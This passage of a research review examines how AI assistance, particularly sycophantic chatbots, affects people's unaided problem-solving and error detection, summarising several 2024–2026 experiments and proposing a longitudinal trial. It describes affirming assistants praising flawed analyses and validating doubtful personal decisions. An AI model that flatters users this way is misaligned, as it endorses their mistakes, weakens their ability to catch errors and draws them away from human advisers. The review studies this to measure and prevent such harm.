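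The experiment's own data could provide a small test of this. The order of the conditions was random, so many participants faced a problem without a chatbot after several chats. The seven problems with correct answers should have roughly 1,200 unaided answers in total. Researchers could compare these answers between people who had until then mostly used the more sycophantic chatbot and people who had mostly used the ordinary one. Each person had at most seven short chats, so the comparison could reveal only an effect that appears within an hour. It would also measure how well people solve problems rather than how well they find errors in finished work.

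## Taking the assistant away after a period of practice

In some experiments on AI assistance, one group practises with an AI assistant and another practises without it. Everyone then takes the same test without the assistant. If the researchers assigned people to groups at random, a clear difference in test scores probably comes from how people practised.

People who practised with AI may later score lower than people who practised alone, even if they haven't lost any skill. People who practise alone often improve, and the AI group may only have missed out on that improvement. The AI group may also be less willing to work at a problem once the help has gone.

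### Fractions with and without a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of about 15 minutes each with 1,222 American adults. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

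People who had practised with AI solved 57% of those three problems, and people who had practised alone solved 74%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. Someone who couldn't do fractions would fail that requirement when working alone but pass it easily with AI. This requirement and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people who practised alone, but only six of the 191 who practised with AI.

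Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may have inflated the gap. The exclusions could even explain the whole gap, because if everyone excluded had scored zero on the last three problems, the averages would have been 55% with AI and 54% without. That assumption is extreme, but people who couldn't solve three of the first 12 problems would probably have scored very low.

The second experiment fixed this. All 667 participants first did three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded those who solved none. The exclusions removed similar shares of both groups (12% and 13%). The group without AI also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen, and they lost it when the other group lost the AI. The gap shrank to about 6 percentage points (71% with AI, 77% without). It was still statistically significant (p = .019), but the true difference could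 plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points.

The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college entrance test. Each question gave two short texts and asked how one text's author would respond to the other. After five practice questions, people who had used AI got 76% of the last three right, compared with 89% for those who hadn't. The analysis included only 168 people, so the size of this gap is even less certain.

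The reading task comes a little closer to error detection. In one practice question, the first text cites chemical traces in bones as evidence of early maize farming, and the second notes that eating fish could leave similar traces. The reader has to recognise this objection, which is a different skill from finding a fault that nobody has pointed out.

### Giving up or getting it wrong

Every problem had a skip button, and participants knew they wouldn't be penalized for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign that someone has stopped trying. If a test records only right and wrong answers, a person who can't do a problem looks the same as one who doesn't attempt it.

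| Final problems, without AI | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First experiment, practised with AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| First experiment, practised alone | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Second experiment, practised with AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| Second experiment, practised alone | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading, practised with AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| Reading, practised alone | 89% | 1% | 90% |

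In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (p = .239). The evidence that AI makes people give up therefore comes from the reading experiment and the first experiment, where the exclusions could have distorted the skipping results as well.

Skipping also explains only part of the gap in scores, because people who had used AI did worse even on the problems they attempted. In the second experiment, if they had skipped as rarely as the others but kept their own success rate on the problems they attempted, their score would have risen only from 71% to about 73%.

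That doesn't prove the rest of the gap is lost ability, since a person who has lost interest may type a careless answer instead of skipping. Someone who doesn't know how to divide fractions may also skip for that reason. Participants earned the same amount whatever they answered. If researchers paid for correct answers on the final problems and the gap disappeared, reduced effort would be the likelier explanation.

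Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After getting instant answers, people may find working alone slower and harder than they used to. People who haven't worked alone may also not learn what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

### Why comparing kinds of user proves little

After the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. These differences alone don't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

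But participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it practised without AI, just like the comparison group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems. An assistant they didn't use can't have taught them anything extra, so they were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The groups had scored about the same on the opening problems, but there were only three, all easy, so they couldn't measure ability well.

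*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts experiments like this in a separate category, because researchers assign access to AI at random but participants choose how to use it. Researchers can avoid this problem by also assigning the kind of use at random. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, identify six experiments that did this, for example by having the AI withhold answers or by requiring people to take notes. In four of the six, people steered away from handing over the work scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests than people who used the same AI freely. The other two found no clear benefit.

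This is reasonable evidence that how people use AI matters. It is weaker evidence on whether using AI well is better than not using it, because both groups in these comparisons had AI.

### A guarded tutor in mathematics classes

The best-known of the six, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), does include students without AI. It covered nearly a thousand students in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. Some practised with a version of GPT-4 that would give them solutions, much like an ordinary chatbot. Others had a guarded tutor that offered teacher-designed hints instead.

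According to the summary of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students who had used the unrestricted version later scored 17% lower without AI than students who had never had it. The drop is relative, so a student who would otherwise have scored 60 would have scored about 50. Students who had used the guarded tutor largely avoided this drop.

The guarded tutor withheld answers and also included the teachers' knowledge of the material, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Against Deskilling* that students with the unrestricted version did better during practice and didn't recognise that they later did worse. A survey asking students whether AI had harmed their learning would have missed the effect.

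### Learning a programming library

Programmers increasingly have to find errors in code that AI has written. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution on request. After up to 35 minutes on the tasks, everyone took a quiz on the library without AI.

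The programmers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The programmers with AI were not significantly faster at the tasks.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which tested whether people could identify and diagnose errors in code. These questions come closer than anything else in these experiments to an unassisted test of error detection. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI did better because they had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. That fits Bainbridge's view that diagnostic skill needs both use and feedback. Programmers get feedback when a program crashes, but a misleading sales comparison produces no such signal.

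The debugging result is only suggestive, however. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned the analysis, and the quiz had only 14 questions, covering debugging, concepts and reading code. A score on debugging questions also doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. And since no participant knew Trio beforehand, the experiment measured failure to gain a skill rather than loss of an existing one. An analyst who has checked reports for years might lose much less.

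Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the programmers who had AI by how they used it. The four who repeatedly asked the chatbot to fix or verify their code averaged 24% on the quiz, the lowest of any group. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Four people are too few to support the worrying conclusion that having an assistant check one's work is the worst way to use it, and weaker programmers probably needed more checking.

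In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. They then switched to a recruitment platform that let them record screens. Liu and colleagues only asked participants not to use other AI tools, so some of the answers they counted as unaided may have had help.

### Feedback on one's own use of AI

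A guarded tutor preserves practice by refusing to give answers, but people can get them from another chatbot. Maier and colleagues tried to change what users ask for without restricting what the assistant would give them. In August 2026, they had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then take a six-problem test without help. During practice, the assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if someone explicitly asked for it.

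After each problem, some participants got feedback that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. A small chart showed how much of the work they had done themselves. Other participants earned more points the less they relied on the assistant. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

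| Practised with | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). The differences look smaller as percentages. The groups with feedback, combined, asked for full answers on about 12% of problems, compared with about 16% for the other two groups that had AI, and scored 66% on the test, compared with 60%.

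Maier and colleagues predicted both effects and used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of .026 and .030. Two-sided tests would have put both p-values just above the usual .05 threshold. The benefit is plausible but needs replication.

The points had no significant effect on requests for full answers (odds ratio 0.66) or on test scores (0.76). People who could earn them used the assistant less overall, but full answers still made up most of the help they asked for. The points may have discouraged useful questions as well as lazy ones. Real money might have had a different effect.

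In a secondary analysis, Maier and colleagues measured how well participants' confidence ratings, given after each test answer, distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is directly relevant to error detection, because someone who is less confident in their wrong answers has some sense of where their mistakes are. The groups did not differ significantly. The measure is crude with only six answers per person, but longer studies could easily include it.

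Unlike Liu and colleagues, Maier and colleagues found no clear harm from AI without safeguards. The AI-only group scored three points lower than the group without AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall like the one Liu found. Maier and colleagues think their assistant did less harm because people had to ask explicitly for a full answer. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for one, while 61% of Liu's participants said they used AI mainly for answers. Maier's participants also knew from the start that they would be tested without the assistant, which gave them a reason to practise.

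### Logic puzzles and board games

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried raising the penalty for asking for help. Their 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using a set of clues. Each solved puzzle earned one point towards a small bonus. During a 20-minute middle phase, some participants could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object, losing either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request. Everyone also solved puzzles without help before and after this phase.

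After the AI was taken away, the three groups were about equally accurate. But people given the cheaper help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 seconds for people given no AI and 87 for people given the more expensive help. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed this difference, which suggests that cheap help may have slowed learning without making people more error-prone.

The effect of price is uncertain. People with cheap help averaged twice as many requests (6.7 against 3.3), but the numbers varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. About 40% of the people who could ask for help never did. Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of the middle phase working alone improved more. They present this as an association, because participants chose how long to work before asking.

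Assisted performance was also a poor predictor of what people could do alone. When Wu and colleagues predicted final performance from the middle phase, their predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for people who hadn't.

In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), people talked to an assistant while finishing a board game, then finished similar games alone. The researchers gave the assistant the best move each time so that its advice would be sound. In Othello, where the aim is to hold most of the 64 discs, people with the assistant finished the first game with an average of 27.3 discs, compared with 21.5 for a group without it. In the next two games, which everyone played alone, the groups differed by only 0.25 discs per game (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09).

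People who had used the assistant still rated their success in those later games significantly higher than the other group rated theirs. They seem to have finished the practice period more confident than the other group but no more skilled.

Among people who had the assistant, those who more often explained their thinking to it did better alone afterwards (correlation 0.36), and those who more often asked it for moves did worse (−0.22). An earlier study with Connect Four had shown similar patterns. Li and colleagues didn't assign anyone to explain their thinking, so the people who did may simply have been more engaged with the game. When the researchers reworded real messages and sent them to the assistant again, direct requests for a move drew more direct answers, but this doesn't show that wording changes what the user learns.

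Li's assistant also had access to the best move and was not instructed to agree. Thinking aloud could work less well with an affirming assistant, which might just endorse a user's mistaken reasoning.

### Whether any design beat practice without AI

None of the protective designs clearly left people better off than practising without AI. The guarded tutor mostly prevented a loss, and feedback brought Maier's participants back to about the level of people who had practised alone. In the logic puzzles, people who had received the more expensive help were slightly faster than people who had received none, but the difference could easily be chance. Othello players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages beat the group without AI by 1.8 discs per game, but this group of players was self-selected.

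In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who could use ordinary AI then scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI than students who couldn't, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, the advantage was 3.9 points, which is not quite statistically significant (p = .068).

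Cheating was more common among students with AI and may explain some of the first result. Leaving out those who admitted breaking the rules cut the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. No one broke the rules in the test a week later, so its smaller gain is better evidence in that respect.

The task may explain why AI helped here. The students needed information they didn't have, and they used AI mostly to explain concepts. They also had a reason to learn, because each correct answer earned a ticket in a cash lottery. Liu's participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and already knew how to do basic fractions, so AI could teach them little but could easily replace their practice.

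Other evidence suggests that people can learn from AI. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people learning mathematics, those who received hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with under 2% for those who received no help. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of those studies used specially designed tutors, and some compared AI with other teaching methods, so the average doesn't show how an ordinary chatbot affects learning, but it does make it hard to argue that AI assistance generally leaves people less able.

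A student who has had gene editing explained to them may be better at spotting a false claim about it, but Contractor and Reyes tested only what students knew and how well they wrote. Shen and Tamkin's experiment did test fault-finding, and the programmers without AI did better.

### Short sessions and accurate assistants

Most of these tests followed a single session of ten minutes to an hour. A drop in performance just after the assistant is removed could be a brief reaction to losing it or the first sign of an effect that builds up over months. Liu and colleagues say that their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. Contractor and Reyes tested students again after a week, but the students had used AI in only one session, so the delayed test can't show what prolonged use does either.

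The experiments also varied how much help people took, but not whether the assistant agreed with them. The assistants were mostly accurate, often because the researchers had supplied the right answer. Liu's participants saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake, and Maier's and Wu's saw it after every problem. These experiments show what can happen when people lose practice but still get correction, whereas people using an affirming assistant may keep practicing but lose correction.

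The remedies are also designed to address lost practice. Maier's feedback warns people who hand over too much of the work, so the analyst who built the whole sales comparison and asked only for an opinion on it would get no warning.

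## Three weeks with an affirming assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial that they describe as the first longitudinal experiment on how sycophantic AI affects its users. The trial dealt with personal advice and didn't test error detection, but much of its design would suit a study that did.

### Twelve conversations about doubtful decisions

The trial included 1,364 American adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to an affirming assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one, or no AI. People with an assistant had 12 conversations, about one every other day, of 7 to 20 turns each.

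For each conversation, participants picked one of 16 topics. The researchers had written the topics around actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. This was sensible, because affirming and neutral assistants should differ most when the user may be making a mistake.

All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o with the same settings. A single instruction made one of them affirming. The neutral assistant needed two steps because language models tend to agree with users by default. The model first wrote a reply with no instruction about stance, and then a second pass removed any validating or affirming language. The challenging assistant had the neutral one's instructions plus a hidden earlier exchange in which a user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning.

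Suppose a user plans to end a friendship because the friend forgot their birthday. The affirming assistant might praise the user for setting a boundary. The neutral one might discuss how to tell the friend but not say whether the plan is good or bad. The challenging one might ask whether a forgotten birthday outweighs years of friendship.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran benchmark tests on the assistants before the trial, had a language model rate a sample of the trial's conversations, and asked participants how their assistant had behaved. All three checks confirmed that the assistants differed as intended.

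However, the affirming assistant also gave different advice, which focused more on the user and was less considerate of other people. As in the debugging experiment, this makes it hard to separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of worse advice. Removing affirming phrases may also have made the neutral assistant sound colder, so some of the difference could be due to warmth.

### Who stayed to the end

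Of the people with an assistant, 84.3% completed all 12 conversations. Those without AI only had to fill in a survey at the start and another at the end, and 90% completed both.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between conditions (p = 0.36). However, the reported statistics fit a test of only three of the four groups, presumably the three with assistants. If the four groups were about equal in size, the difference in dropout between people with an assistant and people without AI would arise by chance only about one time in 100. Dropout is therefore less likely to bias comparisons between assistants than comparisons with the group that had no AI.

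### What changed

People normally prefer to take personal problems to close friends and family rather than to a chatbot. This preference weakened among people who used the affirming assistant, and by the end they were nearly as willing to consult the assistant. The effect was small (d = 0.19, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations). They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (d = 0.20). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen user of the affirming assistant would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the comparison assistant about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

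These effects might look even smaller if calculated the usual way. For outcomes measured weekly, Ibrahim and colleagues divided the difference by the spread of people's averages over the trial, which is usually narrower than the spread of single ratings.

Companion experiments suggest why the preference shifted. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an affirming or a neutral assistant, then imagined raising it with someone they would normally ask for advice. Those who had talked to the affirming assistant expected it to take more effort to make that person understand. In another, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

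This matters for error detection because people rely heavily on others to correct them. If the analyst with the flawed sales comparison starts to find colleagues more tiring than the assistant, the analyst may stop showing them drafts. Then neither the colleagues nor the assistant would correct the analyst's errors. But the trial measured willingness to seek personal advice, and a workplace may require colleagues to review the analyst's work anyway.

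### Why unchanged humility is weak reassurance

Intellectual humility, roughly the readiness to accept that one might be wrong, hardly differed between groups (d = 0.01). People who used the affirming assistant also ended up no more certain than those who used the neutral one.

The result for certainty may seem surprising given Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that a single session with an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot left people more confident in their final choices. They also thought sycophancy might have stronger effects when the topic is tied to people's identity, which could include close relationships. But they compared using the chatbot with using no chatbot. Talking a problem through with any assistant may make people surer, in which case a neutral assistant would have much the same effect as an affirming one.

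The trial was large enough to rule out a big change in humility ratings. If about 290 people finished in each group, the margin of error would be at most about 0.16. But participants rated their own humility, and nobody gave them faulty work to review. The analyst could sincerely agree that they are often wrong and still approve a report that leaves out everyone who quit the course. Their sensitivity (d′) could fall from 1.68 to 1.09, as in the earlier example, without any change in how humble they feel.

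People can also come to trust an assistant less without being less influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about real conflicts. Some saw a label warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The label made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective. It did not reliably reduce the chatbot's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, so measuring trust alone would have made the warning seem effective.

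### What an error-detection study could borrow

A study of error detection could reuse the random assignment, the two-step method for making a neutral assistant, and the checks on what each assistant said. It could also set a minimum conversation length, as Ibrahim and colleagues did, so every participant gets a known amount of exposure. More than four in five people kept up the trial's fairly demanding schedule for three weeks, which is encouraging.

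The conversations would need to be about work that can be shown to be wrong, such as an analysis that leaves out customers who cancelled. It is hard to establish whether someone should have ended a friendship. Researchers would also need to give participants the unassisted test described earlier, before and after the trial.

The group without AI had no task between surveys, which was reasonable in a trial about personal advice. In a study of error detection, people without AI should do the same work alone, because otherwise they would get far less practice than the other groups.

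Participants may also use other chatbots during a study, and asking them how much may not be enough. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but people who had the option used it for 47%. On the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. These figures compare stated preferences with behaviour, so they don't show that people misreport past use, but they are a good reason to record outside use where participants consent.

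Three weeks is also short for a study of deskilling, because a decline in error detection might take longer to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues say the effects they measured might grow or level off over months or years.

### A survey in which confidence fell

Asking AI users whether they can still check their work would be much cheaper. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German technical university in three waves between January and July 2025. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The share confident that they could check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 85.7% in the first wave to 91.4% in the second, then fell to 68.1% in the third.

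The fall of nearly 18 points was measured in small waves of 21, 36 and 23 respondents. The percentages correspond to about 18 out of 21 people in the first wave and 15 out of 22 in the third. If these were separate random samples from a population whose confidence hadn't changed, a difference at least this large would occur more than a quarter of the time. Hümmer and colleagues did not run any statistical tests.

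The respondents also changed between waves. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence and Culture* (Hümmer, Shyiramunda and Cummings-Koether, 2025), the survey's methodology paper, reports that some people answered every wave, some answered intermittently, and some answered only once. For the third wave, the team also recruited through the university's Facebook page. Because the results are totals for each wave, they don't show whether any individual became less confident.

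The survey included the same four mathematics problems in each wave, ranging from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem. Respondents got 75.0% of their answers right in the first wave, 76.1% in the second and 72.3% in the third. But they could use ChatGPT, so these scores don't measure unassisted ability. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested anyone's ability to verify an answer. They suggest asking people in future studies to find errors in deliberately faulty AI solutions.

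Even the scores are uncertain. In one table, 11 of 23 people (47.8%) solved the hardest problem in the third wave, but in another the share is 13.0%, which would be three people.

The change in confidence also depended on the question. The share of people who thought they could check answers to complex problems in general fell from 65.0% in the first wave to 59.1% in the third. But the share who said they could prove their answer to the hardest of the four problems rose from 66.7% to 80.0%.

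### Lost skill, better judgment or different people

Even if the fall in confidence was real, the survey does not show whether respondents lost skill or became more realistic about it. The share who said they could check a difficult answer fell from 86% in the first wave to 68% in the third. The share who actually could may have fallen by the same amount, or it may have been 68% all along.

People who use AI every day will presumably see it make mistakes that are hard to spot, and may conclude that checking is harder than they thought. If this made their confidence more realistic, it would improve their calibration, which *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) defines as the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across many judgments is right about 70% of the time.

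Some respondents may also have received trust-calibration training. The team's report on the second wave, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, says they planned to add this training and verification aids in the third wave. If they did so, confidence could have fallen because the training worked.

A change in who answered could produce the same fall in confidence without any individual changing. The share of students rose from 43% in the first wave to 61% in the third, and students may be less sure of themselves than staff. The rise in students alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because it would lower confidence by 18 points, about the size of the observed fall, only if every non-student was confident and no student was. But the third-wave volunteers could have differed from earlier respondents in many other ways.

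Hümmer and colleagues had no comparison group that went without AI, so even if they had followed the same people and found that their skill declined, they could not have shown that AI caused it.

An affirming assistant might well produce the opposite pattern, with skill falling while confidence stays high. An analyst whose assistant praises every draft has little reason to suspect a problem, and might say in the survey that they can check a difficult analysis as well as ever.

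### Comparing confidence with performance

People's ratings of their own performance can be nearly unrelated to how well they did. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), participants tried to remember whether each idea, and each elaboration of an idea, came from them or from AI, and then rated how well they had done. Their ratings correlated with their accuracy at 0.13 for ideas and 0.25 for elaborations, and they were overconfident on both.

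Maier and colleagues asked people to predict their scores on the six-problem fractions test described earlier. On average, people who had practised without AI solved 0.93 more problems than they predicted, and people who had practised with ordinary AI solved 0.53 more. Given the test scores, this means the AI group predicted a slightly higher score than the group without AI (about 3.2 against 3.0) but scored slightly lower (3.7 against 3.9). The differences are small enough to be chance, but anyone who saw only the predictions would have ranked the groups in the wrong order.

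Maier and colleagues also compared people's confidence in each answer with whether that answer was right, which makes confidence more informative. On their scale, 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help predict which answers are right, and 1 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The group without AI averaged 0.75 and the group with ordinary AI averaged 0.70, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

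This measure requires each person to have at least one right and one wrong answer. With only six problems, 303 of the 704 participants got everything right or everything wrong, so Maier and colleagues had to leave them out. A study of error detection that used this measure would need cases where most people catch some errors and miss others.

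## How a longitudinal trial could detect a decline

No study described so far combines months of using an affirming assistant with an unassisted test of error detection. A trial could do both with mostly published methods. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a protocol for measuring what people can do alone after practising with an AI fact-checker. Gan and Gan have a protocol for tracking how well an organisation's staff retain the ability to check work. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues showed that researchers can assign people to an affirming assistant and keep most of them using it. The combined design below is a proposal, as are any details without a named source.

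### Four groups doing the same work

Researchers would randomly assign people who write or review analyses to an affirming assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. Ibrahim's trial used the same four groups, but in this one the people without AI would do the same work as everyone else. Twice a week for 24 weeks, each participant would write a short analysis from a supplied data file. Some files would contain a trap that makes it easy to write a faulty analysis, such as customers who cancelled partway through the year.

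People with an assistant would discuss their draft with it before submitting. When the draft is sound, all three assistants would supply the same facts, calculations and suggestions. If this help differed, one group might improve more just because it had a more useful assistant.

Suppose an analyst runs a comparison on a file of 1,040 customers but leaves out the 212 who cancelled. All three assistants would mention that the comparison covers 828 of the 1,040 customers. The affirming assistant would add that focusing on current customers was a smart choice. The neutral one would add nothing, and the challenging one would ask whether including the other 212 would change the result.

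The affirming and neutral assistants give the same facts, so a difference between their users would come from the endorsement. The debugging experiment could not isolate that effect. But a real affirming assistant might not mention the missing customers at all, so the trial could understate the harm.

Ibrahim's assistants all had the same instructions on tone and formatting and kept no memory of earlier conversations, which would also help in a longitudinal trial. Trattner recommends archiving the model version, prompts and outputs. A company might change or withdraw its model over six months, so researchers would be safer running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers.

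Some people won't agree to work without AI. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, a growing number declined to take part for this reason, which probably made the estimated speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others. Researchers could ask participants to give up AI only for the study's own tasks, and to agree to any of the four possible assignments before learning which one they got. Some heavy users would still stay away, but they would be missing from every group, so the comparison between groups would remain fair.

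### Sound reports and altered copies

In the main test, people would review other people's reports without AI. Gan and Gan recommend using new cases that independent experts have judged, and planting errors where natural ones are too rare. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes how researchers made such material for trainee doctors. They took five published papers with various designs and, with the authors' permission, introduced ten errors into each by violating guidelines for reporting research.

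That works for teaching, but a test with only faulty papers can't measure false alarms. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned a medical journal's reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) gives the number of reviewers as 607. According to ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open science publishing, both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the untrained group. But training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection, so they may only have become more willing to object.

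To measure both hits and false alarms, researchers could prepare two versions of each report, one sound and one with a single planted fault. Half the participants would see each version, so the subject, length and style would not reveal which reports were faulty. Experts who didn't know where the faults were would check both versions first, because if a supposedly sound report contained a real mistake, a correct objection to it would count as a false alarm.

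The faults should include several types, such as leaving out people who quit, counting revenue twice, or dividing by the wrong total. Gan and Gan caution that planted errors measure only how well people detect the types planted. Trattner distinguishes test items by how closely they resemble the practice material. A second sales report with missing customers would be a near case, and a hospital study that omits patients who left early would be a far one. If people got worse only on near cases, they might have learned a particular bad habit, while getting worse on both would suggest a broader decline.

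Each participant would take four tests, so researchers would need four sets of reports. Following Trattner's advice, they would rotate the sets, with a quarter of each group starting with each one. Otherwise, low scores on an unusually hard final set could look like a decline. Half of the reports in each set would be faulty, because people object less readily when faults are rare.

For each report, participants would approve or object, rate their certainty, and mark the fault if they saw one. Researchers would use the certainty ratings to check the equal-spread assumption behind d′, and the marks to estimate how many correct objections were lucky guesses. Participants would not learn the answers until after the last test.

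### People's own work and the assistant's answers

An affirming assistant endorses errors in people's own work, so researchers should test separately whether people can find those errors. A week after each test, participants would write an analysis alone from a file with several features meant to cause mistakes, then return two days later to correct it. Researchers would count the errors in the first draft and those left in the final version.

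The share of errors that people catch would be a misleading main outcome here. If the neutral group makes four errors on average and catches two, while the affirming group makes five and catches two, the shares are 50% and 40%. But the affirming group's extra error might have been hard to spot. The number of errors left in the final version (two versus three) is a fairer comparison because it includes every participant and everything they wrote, though it doesn't separate making errors from failing to catch them.

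In a third test, participants would check answers written by an AI system, half of them faulty, without being able to talk to it. Researchers could randomly label some of the answers as a colleague's work. If the affirming group missed more errors only in answers labeled as AI-written, the problem would be misplaced trust in AI rather than a general loss of skill.

### When to test

Participants would take the tests before the first session, after 12 weeks, after 24 weeks, and after a further eight weeks without the assistant. This washout period helps distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones. In the peer-review trial, the benefit of training was no longer apparent six months later, which is why a late test is worthwhile.

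The point in a session when accuracy is tested also matters. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had people judge news items alone, discuss them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judge new items alone. They repeated this after two and four weeks. Accuracy on the items judged after the chatbot discussion fell by 15.3 percentage points over the four weeks. Accuracy at the start of each session fell by only 6.8 points, which could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

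Rani and colleagues suggest that fatigue or short-term dependence contributed to the larger drop. Each test had only four new items and no group worked without AI, so the study can't show whether the chatbot caused either decline. Their suggestion is still a good reason to hold the main test before participants use the assistant that day.

### Scores with and without the assistant

On another day, participants would review a second set of reports, some with the assistant and some without. Gan and Gan propose this comparison to find out what an aid contributes. In their model, the d′² of a person using the aid equals the person's own d′² plus the aid's. If the measured value is lower than that sum, the person and the aid may be relying on the same evidence, or the person may be using the aid badly, for example by deferring to it.

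An assistant that approves everything gives no information about which reports are faulty, so any shortfall suggests deference. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of faults and objects to 20% of sound reports, but accepts the assistant's approval without checking on a quarter of all reports. The reviewer then catches 60% of faults and objects to 15% of sound reports. As a result, d′ falls from 1.68 to 1.29 and d′² from 2.83 to 1.66, a shortfall of about 1.2.

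Researchers should randomize which reports come with assistance and the order of the reports. Trattner describes a study in which 552 adults judged four health claims with AI and then four without it. Accuracy dropped from 88.6% to 69.2% in one group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in another. Losing the assistant probably explains much of the drop, but the unassisted claims always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

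### Paying for accuracy

Each unassisted test would have two halves in random order. Participants would receive a flat fee for one half, and the same fee plus a bonus for every correct decision in the other. If a gap between groups closed in the bonus half, that would suggest the gap came from reduced effort.

The bonus must be the same for approving a sound report as for objecting to a faulty one, because paying only for faults found would encourage people to object to everything. It should also stay the same throughout the trial. Wu and colleagues paid $0.15 per point in the first two phases of their puzzle experiment and $0.18 in the last, so part of the improvement in the last phase might reflect extra effort.

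A bonus can't completely separate effort from skill. Some people may not care about a few dollars, and others may be so out of the habit of checking that they don't know where to direct the extra effort. Recording the time spent on each report would help. If the affirming group takes as long as the neutral group in the bonus half and still does worse, reduced effort becomes a less likely explanation.

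### The main comparison

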